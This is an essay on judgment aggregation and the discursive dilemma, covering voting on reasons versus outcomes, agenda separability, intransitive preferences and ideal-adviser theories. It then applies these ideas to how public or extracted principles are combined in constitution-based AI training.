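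Kornhauser and Sager doubt that reasons should always come first. In one of their examples, three friends are choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro because she thinks its food is better. Jane also wants the bistro, but only because it is nearer, and she admits that the rib restaurant has better food. Lisa wants the rib restaurant for its food. If they vote on reasons, the rib restaurant wins, because two of the three say that food quality should decide and two say that the rib restaurant has better food. But it would be bizarre to send them there when two of them want the bistro.

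Pettit could answer that choosing a restaurant is a matter of taste, for which nobody owes a justification, so Kornhauser and Sager turn to a factual question. Three policymakers must decide whether to make drastic cuts in car emissions. They agree that the cuts make sense only if serious warming is coming and new technology will not prevent it. A majority accepts each claim, but only one policymaker accepts both. Suppose she is just 60 per cent sure of each, and the two claims are unrelated. She should then be only 36 per cent sure that both are true, and should oppose the cuts herself. Voting on reasons would then lead to a policy that all three oppose. With other levels of confidence, voting on reasons does better, so Kornhauser and Sager reject a general rule in either direction.

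Kornhauser and Sager's example about values comes closest to the charter. A third of a community thinks that abortion takes a person's life and wants to keep the restrictions on it. Another third wants to ease them to promote equality between women and men, and the last third wants to ease them to protect personal autonomy. A two-thirds majority therefore favors easing the restrictions, but equality and autonomy each lose two to one as reasons for doing so. Kornhauser and Sager point out that people often revise a principle to fit a firm conviction about a case. The majority may be more certain that the present law is unjust than of either theory about why. In that case, the law's injustice is itself the community's reason for changing it.

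This weakens the claim that reasons should come first, because nobody can then say in advance which propositions are the reasons. Voters 1 and 3 already disagree about that, since they reason through the charter in opposite directions.

### Must a group be consistent across its reasons?

Kornhauser and Sager also argue that Pettit's requirement extends far beyond a single decision. Suppose a community passes three laws over several years. The first makes sense only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. If the community voted on A and B each time, it has both affirmed and denied each one. Its stated reasons give the losing side no better justification than a bare vote on each law would have. So a community that takes the requirement seriously must keep its reasons consistent across its whole body of law and decide whether each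 new vote on a principle repeals the older laws that relied on the opposite answer.

Elected legislators may also split over the reasons for a law even when two thirds of the public supports it for one shared reason. If they vote reason by reason, they may reject a law that the public wants and can justify. Pettit's requirement would then have to specify whose reasons must be consistent.

Ronald Dworkin, the legal philosopher who made "integrity" a political ideal, wanted a judge's decisions to fit the outcomes of earlier cases, whatever reasons the earlier judges gave. Kornhauser and Sager observe that a group cannot always follow its majorities on both reasons and outcomes, so anyone who compares a group to a rational person must still explain which it should follow.

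Pettit is right that a community should not enforce a charter while accepting principles that condemn it. But all three bases produce consistent charters, so the demand for consistency does not help the community choose between them.

Kornhauser and Sager propose that courts let the judges vote on the method case by case. This could work if judges choose between methods on principle, but it would not settle the charter if the voters care about results and can predict them. In that case, the rankings that produced a majority cycle among the packages produce the same cycle among the methods. Voters 1 and 3 prefer voting on A and "alike" to voting on A and B, voters 1 and 2 prefer voting on A and B to voting on B and "alike", and voters 2 and 3 prefer voting on B and "alike" to voting on A and "alike".

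### Deciding only on actions

The opposite reply is that a group should decide what to do and leave each member's reasons private. List calls this the minimal liberal account. An atheist may vote to protect a natural habitat but object to a declaration that the community is protecting God's creation. If three legislators want to protect the habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons, each reason fails two to one, so voting on reasons could block something they all want.

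Restricting the vote to actions shortens the list of possible components but doesn't pick out one basis. For the charter, the restriction seems to favour voting on A and B, since both are policies, but "alike" can be a policy too. Keeping the parliament and the government in one city was as practical a proposal as moving either, and a community could pass a law that ties the future of farming to the legal status of animals.

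List thinks the right approach depends on the decision. He describes three cases with the same pattern of votes and recommends different treatments. In the habitat case, he would hold a vote only on protection, which passes unanimously. In a criminal trial, three judges each think the defendant committed a different one of three crimes. List would have them vote on each crime separately, so no crime gets a majority and the defendant goes free. His reasons are that a court must say what it is punishing and should avoid convicting the innocent. In the last case, three judges each find a different flaw in an earlier trial. List would have them vote directly on whether to repeat it, because here a direct vote protects the defendant.

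He concludes that the votes alone do not determine the right decision. In the two court cases, people largely agree on which mistake would be worse, and that helps them choose a procedure. But the charter's voters disagree about this, since the abolitionist thinks it would be far worse to mistakenly continue farming than to mistakenly end it, and the farmer thinks the reverse.

### Separating unrelated topics

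The drafters' hope is partly justified. Some topics are unrelated, and a group that uses a suitable rule can decide them separately without changing the result. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) defines this property precisely. Suppose an agenda divides into two parts, and every consistent judgment set on one part is compatible with every consistent set on the other. A rule is agenda separable if, for every such division, applying it to each part and joining the results gives the same outcome as applying it to the whole agenda.

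Agenda separability is weaker than the independence condition, which requires the group to decide each proposition separately. Under an agenda-separable rule, votes on A may affect the result on B if the agenda connects them, but votes on an unrelated matter, such as a new library, may not affect either. So nobody can change the charter's treatment of animals by misreporting their view on the library.

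Lang and colleagues proved that the distance-based rule and the ranked agenda rule are agenda separable. A rule that upholds as many majority judgments as it consistently can is also agenda separable, but the maximin rule, which minimises the disagreements of the worst-off voter, is not.

Suppose one voter wants a hunting ban and a library, another wants only the ban, and a third wants only the library. If the group applies this last rule to hunting alone, yes and no tie, because either answer leaves somebody with one disagreement. The library vote ties in the same way. But if the group decides both together, it must adopt both, since every other package leaves somebody with two disagreements. Adding the library to the ballot therefore settles the hunting question. An egalitarian could defend this, because someone who loses on one topic may deserve to win on another, but would then have to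 give up dividing the ballot by topic.

Agenda separability does not help to choose a basis. Lang and colleagues note that two propositions can count as independent even when they share a part. A and "alike" count as independent as long as B is not on the agenda, just as A and B do when "alike" is not on it.

Ideally, a voting rule would be immune to the choice of basis, meaning that its result doesn't depend on how the drafters divided the topics, and agenda separable, meaning that it keeps unrelated topics apart. The plurality rule has only the first property. In the seven-voter community, it selects "both", whereas separate votes on A and B select "A only".

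### One person with several criteria

A voter who works out her own view one criterion at a time before she votes can face the same problem, because her criteria can conflict in the same way as voters do. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested this by asking 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

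| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| y | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| z | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

From best to worst, the partners rank x, y, z on intelligence; y, z, x on looks; and z, x, y on wealth. These are Ana, Ben and Cleo's rankings in Condorcet's paradox, with criteria in place of people. Each partner beats one rival on two of the three criteria and loses to the other on two, so a student who always chose the partner with more advantages would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

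Seventeen of the 62 students made those choices, and the other 45 chose consistently. As a group, the students also chose in a cycle, preferring x to y by 39 to 23, y to z by 57 to 5, and z to x by 33 to 29. May argued that utility theory, which requires transitive preferences, cannot even approximately describe what many people want.

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found cycles in choices between simple lotteries. They designed the lotteries around a mathematical paradox in which one random amount will probably exceed a second, the second a third, and the third the first. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of choice. The result shows that cycles can be systematic, but it doesn't show that they are common, because the lotteries were chosen to invite them. Psychologists still disagree about how many apparent cycles come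 from real preferences and how many from random variation in people's answers.

Most of May's students avoided a cycle, and a person can avoid one in ways that a group can't. She can decide that looks matter half as much as intelligence, or change her weights after seeing the results, without comparing her satisfaction with anyone else's. But dividing a moral vision into criteria doesn't remove the need to weigh them, and someone who only counts how many criteria favor one option over another can end up with no best option.

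### Ideal advisers who disagree

If the voters disagree only because they are ignorant, biased or muddled, wiser people would not need a voting rule. Several philosophers define moral facts by what idealized people would prefer. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, knows every non-moral fact, can imagine anything, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Adler asks what the moral facts would be if idealized people still ranked the options differently. Richard Brandt, who proposed a theory of this kind, allowed that fully rational people might not all support the same moral code.

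Adler allows the moral ranking to leave some options incomparable, which Arrow's theorem does not. He keeps Arrow's other conditions and adds that the ranking must treat all advisers alike. With three or more options, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. It ranks one option at least as high as another only when every adviser does.

Suppose the three charter voters were ideal advisers and kept their rankings of the packages. All three put "B only" last, so it would be a moral fact that this is the worst package. There would be no fact about whether any of the other three is better than another.

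Adler also considers the case where ideal advisers can disagree only in limited ways, which makes other rules possible, including majority voting. But if the moral ranking must depend only on how advisers order the options, one further mild condition brings back the Unanimity Rule. Idealizing the advisers removes their mistakes but doesn't provide a way to combine their remaining disagreements. To get more guidance when advisers disagree, a theory would have to use more information than their rankings contain, or let other options affect how two options compare.

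### Combining values or combining conclusions

People who share a list of arguments may still weigh the values behind them differently. They could agree on a ranking of values and then apply it, or each apply their own ranking and then combine the results. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) compares these approaches in a model where each argument appeals to one value and some arguments attack others. An attack fails for anyone who ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

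In their example, three experts discuss a ban on diesel cars. One argument against the ban is that artisans cannot afford new cars. This argument is based on social fairness, while the ban is based on environmental responsibility, so the argument counts only for experts who rank fairness higher. The experts rank four values as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy | infrastructure | fairness | environment |
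| Expert 2 | economy | environment | fairness | infrastructure |
| Expert 3 | fairness | environment | economy | infrastructure |

The Borda rule is one way to combine the rankings. It gives a value one point for each value an expert ranks below it. The economy gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. The argument about artisans therefore counts for the group, as it does for experts 1 and 3. No expert holds the group's ranking, but anyone can use it to explain which arguments prevailed.

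The experts could instead vote on each attack separately. In this example the majority would agree with the Borda ranking on every pair of values. But suppose three people rank three values as Ana, Ben and Cleo ranked x, y and z, and arguments for each value attack arguments for the others. The majority would let arguments for x defeat those for y, arguments for y defeat those for z, and arguments for z defeat those for x, which no ranking of the values could justify.

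Lisowski and colleagues proved that no method of combining the attacks can meet several natural conditions and also guarantee a result that some ranking of values justifies. Combining the values first has a different weakness. Two different rankings can lead a person to accept the same attacks, so the group's result may depend on which ranking we attribute to her, even when her view of every argument is clear.

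Their compromise is to work out each person's ranking of values from the attacks that person accepts, then combine the rankings. This guarantees that some ranking justifies the result. The group must still choose a rule for combining rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to that choice when there are three or more values.

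## AI value specifications built from separate principles

Developers of AI models face a version of the charter problem. A chatbot needs a standard for choosing between answers, and people disagree about what that standard should be. Developers can write the standard as a list of separate principles. In a training method called Constitutional AI, a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) uses such a list, called a constitution, to judge which of two draft answers is better. Developers then train the chatbot on those judgments.

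*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) interprets this method as judgment aggregation over principles. On this reading, the constitution is itself a collective choice, and someone has to decide whose principles to include, which of them conflict and how to break ties.

### Combining people's views and combining principles

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two easily confused tasks. Social aggregation combines different people's judgments or preferences, as in a vote on whether chatbots should be honest. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option into one evaluation of it. Even a person with nobody to disagree with would have to do this to work out what a chatbot should say when honesty would hurt someone.

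In one example, a program must decide whether to censor a post containing the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Three facts about the photograph count for or against each option.

| | Shows a naked child | In the public domain | Historically important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor the post | for | neutral | against |
| Leave it up | against | for | for |

If an option needs at least two points in its favour to be permissible, the program must leave the post up. If a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible. People who agree on every entry in this table could therefore still disagree about the photograph, because they could use different rules to decide what is permissible.

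Baum and Slavkovik divide a moral decision into evaluating the options, identifying the permissible ones, and choosing among those. Each stage may involve combining evaluations or judgments. Uncertainty requires further combining, because the context of the post or the correct moral view may be unknown to the program. They suggest averaging the evaluations, weighted by the probability of each context and view, but somebody must supply those probabilities.

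Baum and Slavkovik argue that developers who ask the public what a model should do only move the moral choices elsewhere, since someone must still decide whose views count, how to record them and which rule combines them. Their argument is conceptual, not experimental, but the need to choose a rule is hard to dispute, because many reasonable rules pick different packages from the same votes. They also think some decisions should not be pooled at all. For example, someone who objects to nudity may want her own phone to block it, whatever other people think.

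### Approving principles one at a time

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to get a constitution from the public. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not put into effect, leaving 275 statements.

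The process combined people's views by scoring each statement separately. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.45, while one with 70 per cent in both scores 0.49, so the method favours statements that both groups like. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723.

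*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) objects that a majority vote chose these principles even though substantial minorities disagreed, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also calls the process a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, since a bare majority was not enough. To reach 0.723, a statement needed at least 72 per cent support in each group, or about 85 per cent if both groups supported it equally. Still, a principle could pass even if more than a quarter of one group did not agree with it.

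The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction, which produced 75 principles. As a result, nobody voted on the exact wording of some principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes principles favoring the response that is as helpful to the user as possible and the response least likely to cause harm. It also includes principles favoring good manners "in every scenario" and openness "without filter". The list has no order of priority and no weights.

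Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. They included each principle independently of the others and left the trade-offs to the model. They also did not weight the statements, although some probably matter more to people than others. So the public took part in the social aggregation but not in the moral aggregation.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. The experiment shows that a usable model can be trained on a list approved piece by piece, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model follows the list.

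Researchers still use the 75 principles as a test. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a language model ranks competing answers to each question under each principle separately, and the researchers count wins. Counting wins combines the principles by a rule that the 2023 participants never voted on.

### Extracting principles from preferences

Principles can also come from preference data, in which a person picks the answer they prefer from a pair. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model propose principles that would explain the recorded choices, but many principles can explain the same choice.

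In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a user who types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two answers politely ask what this means, and a human rater prefers the longer one. The rater wrote that the shorter answer sounded snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might infer that the rater likes detail.

Grounded Constitutional AI starts from raters' written reasons for their preferences and from survey answers about the values AI should follow. A language model rewrites these as candidate principles. Software groups similar candidates, and the language model summarises the most central ones in each group. The method scores candidates from raters' reasons by how well they predict the recorded preferences, and candidates from the survey by how closely the statements in their group resemble each other. The final constitution contains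 the five highest-scoring principles from each source.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | Grounded Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | statements and votes on them | reasons for preferring an answer, and survey answers about values |
| How their views are combined | a separate agreement score for each statement | grouping, summarising and scoring similar statements |
| Do people vote on the principles? | yes, before merging and rewording | no |
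| Who settles conflicts between principles? | the model | nobody directly; training applies one random principle at a time |

Grouping similar statements is a weaker form of social aggregation than voting. A tight cluster shows that several people said much the same thing, but not that anyone else accepts it. Bell and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that people who have never seen the principles support them, and say the people affected should discuss and ratify a constitution before developers use it.

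They also compared people's opinions of whole constitutions with their opinions of the parts. They showed 51 people two lists of ten principles, a grounded list from their own method and a list from Inverse Constitutional AI, and 41 preferred the grounded list for their own use. Another 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each list, and showed no significant difference in how much they liked the two sets. Ratings of seven more specific qualities differed only on fairness, where the Inverse Constitutional AI principles scored higher.

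The losing list is almost entirely about clear, detailed answers. Someone can like each of its principles and still want a constitution that covers bias or false information. A principle's value therefore seems to depend on what else is on the list, as with nonseparable preferences. The evidence is only suggestive, because different people judged the lists and the single principles, and the single principles scored around 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5, which left little room for a difference to appear. The result involves no contradiction or cycle.

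In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have several personas debate each preference to try to recover more of the reasoning behind it. They turn the arguments into principles and give these to a language model or a decision tree, which predicts people's choices. On creative tasks, this method predicted preferences better on average than the methods they compared it with. It is democratic only in that it collects competing arguments, so the name may mislead. The people whose preferences are in the data do not vote on the principles.

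### The same principles, different answers

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the "voters" in social choice theory could be principles instead of people, with each principle used to rank the possible answers. Condorcet's paradox can then arise within a single constitution, even if everybody approves of every principle in it.

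Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of her poem. Answer x is a long, warmly worded critique, answer y is a blunt one-line verdict, and answer z is a short paragraph of flattery. Three of the public principles are truthfulness, concise clarity and friendliness.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | x | y | z |
| Clear and concise | y | z | x |
| Friendly | z | x | y |

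Two of the three principles favour answer x over y, two favour y over z, and two favour z over x. Suppose training picks one of the principles at random for each comparison, and developers then fit a score to each answer, as many training methods do. Each answer wins two thirds of its comparisons with one alternative and loses two thirds of its comparisons with the other. Scores cannot form a cycle, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score, and training gives no guidance on which to choose. This example shows only that the problem is possible.

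*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026) examines how much the method of combining principles matters in practice. The researchers used six language models to extract principles from each of three datasets of human preferences between pairs of answers, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they selected up to 30 principles and applied them to new pairs using several "executors", their term for whatever turns the principles into a decision. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and picked an answer. Another was a majority vote, in which the language model identified which answer, if either, each principle favoured, and the answer favoured by more principles won.

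With the principles held fixed, these two executors picked the same answer 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. Clifford and colleagues then improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and rewriting others based on cases where they failed, and agreement rose to 78.4 per cent.

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and majority vote agree | 73.4% ± 4.2 | 78.4% ± 4.1 |
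| Language model matches the human choice | 64.5% ± 2.0 | 65.5% ± 2.1 |
| Majority vote matches the human choice | 60.7% ± 1.9 | 64.6% ± 2.6 |

This measures ambiguity in how to combine principles. It is not a discursive dilemma, because the majority consists of principles, as a language model applies them, rather than people. Each executor also returns only one answer per pair, so it has no set of judgments that could be inconsistent.

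Many of the refined principles contain exceptions. One calls for complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". Such an exception settles a conflict in advance so that the executor doesn't have to, which may partly explain why agreement rose.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the models' unreliability. When the same model applied the same principle to the same pair twice, and found it relevant both times, it favoured the same answer only about 81 per cent of the time. Two different models agreed about 72 per cent of the time. That figure was close to 80 per cent for some of the stronger pairs of models and about 66 per cent for pairs that included the weakest model, so better models may narrow the gap. But models might also agree because they share background preferences that the constitution doesn't mention. Clifford and colleagues point out that a language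 model can ignore some principles, add its own criteria and resolve conflicts in its own way, so part of its accuracy comes from the model rather than the list of principles.

A constitution approved by the public would probably be at least as ambiguous, but the study by Clifford and colleagues did not test the 75 public principles. It used principles extracted from preference data, many of which concern style, such as whether to use bullet points. The public principles are broader, and several, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities", leave nearly everything to the executor.

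### Looking for inconsistent majorities

No study seems to have measured how often majorities contradict themselves when people vote on principles for AI. In a discursive dilemma of this kind, majorities might agree that a chatbot should always answer truthfully when asked, that truthful answers are sometimes hurtful, and that a chatbot should never give a hurtful answer. These three statements conflict, but each voter could be consistent by rejecting one of them. To detect the contradiction, researchers would need the same people's votes on all three, including the factual claim that truthful answers are sometimes hurtful.

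The 2023 process did not collect such votes systematically. People voted mainly on free-standing rules, and each person saw only a few dozen of the 275 statements. If Polis had shown the statements at random, 15 to 20 people would have voted on any given pair of them and only two or three on any given trio, far too few to tell whether individual voters were consistent.

The high cutoff also rules out some contradictions, because every statement that passed had at least 72.3 per cent support. As with the supermajority rules, this guarantees that any three statements are consistent with each other if each voter's views are consistent. The same guarantee for four statements would require more than 75 per cent support. This assumes that the estimated shares are accurate, and it applies only to the statements before the researchers merged and reworded them.

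Agreement was generally high. On the median statement, the larger of the "agree" and "disagree" camps led by 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of common ground that could guide AI development. It may be, but people agree more easily on vague statements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, quote "The AI should always do the right thing" from the same process and doubt that everyone who approves such a comment shares the same value. A vote on vague principles may avoid contradictions because the voters have not yet voted on the questions that divide them.

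### Weighing principles by judgment

A defender of constitutions could say that this argument treats principles too much like premises in a proof. "Be honest" and "be kind" are compatible considerations that a sensible person weighs in each case, and a capable language model might do the same.

This is a good reply to the charge of logical inconsistency. If principles only count for or against an answer, a group can accept both honesty and kindness without committing itself to anything impossible. Klingefjord and colleagues also accept that a model could rely on its implicit sense of what is good or wise in a given context, but they object that nobody could then know which values it was using, or be sure they were the best available rather than average ones or biases from its training data.

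The reply moves the disagreement from the principles to their weights. Two people can approve all 75 principles and still disagree about hard cases because one puts honesty first and the other puts kindness first. Their votes don't record this difference, so the model's weighing settles a question that the public was divided on and never asked about. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that the weighing will also vary from model to model.

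*Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* recommends having the public deliberate about particular cases as well as principles, to clarify what the principles mean. That would give a model much better guidance. But a verdict on a case depends on principles as a court's verdict depends on its findings, so if people vote on both, the majority's verdicts may conflict with its principles. The discursive dilemma could then recur in the material meant to guide the model.

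Klingefjord and colleagues propose asking people how to weigh values, as well as which values they hold. A chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three deliberately divisive prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It recorded each person's values as descriptions of what they pay attention to in such a situation. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that context, meaning that someone who had learned to choose by the wiser value would no longer need the other. A wiser value may show how to balance two others, such as honesty and tact. These judgements form a "moral graph", which links each value to those that people consider wiser. About 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted wisest.

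Klingefjord and colleagues say they want to avoid aggregating values by vote, because popular or average values lose the details of context and what people learn over time. But collecting many people's judgments about which value is wiser is still social aggregation. If the graph follows the majority on each pair of values, it can contain a majority cycle, though we can't infer from this how often real participants would produce one.

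Conitzer and colleagues describe another way to involve people in the weighing. Each person would rank answers and say how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The AI system would learn to rate answers on each principle separately and use people's overall rankings to learn how to combine the ratings. The weights would come from the public, but people who weigh honesty and kindness differently would have to share one set. Conitzer and colleagues also consider building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. That could work for a personal assistant, but a government that wants one system for all its citizens would still have to choose whose weights to use.
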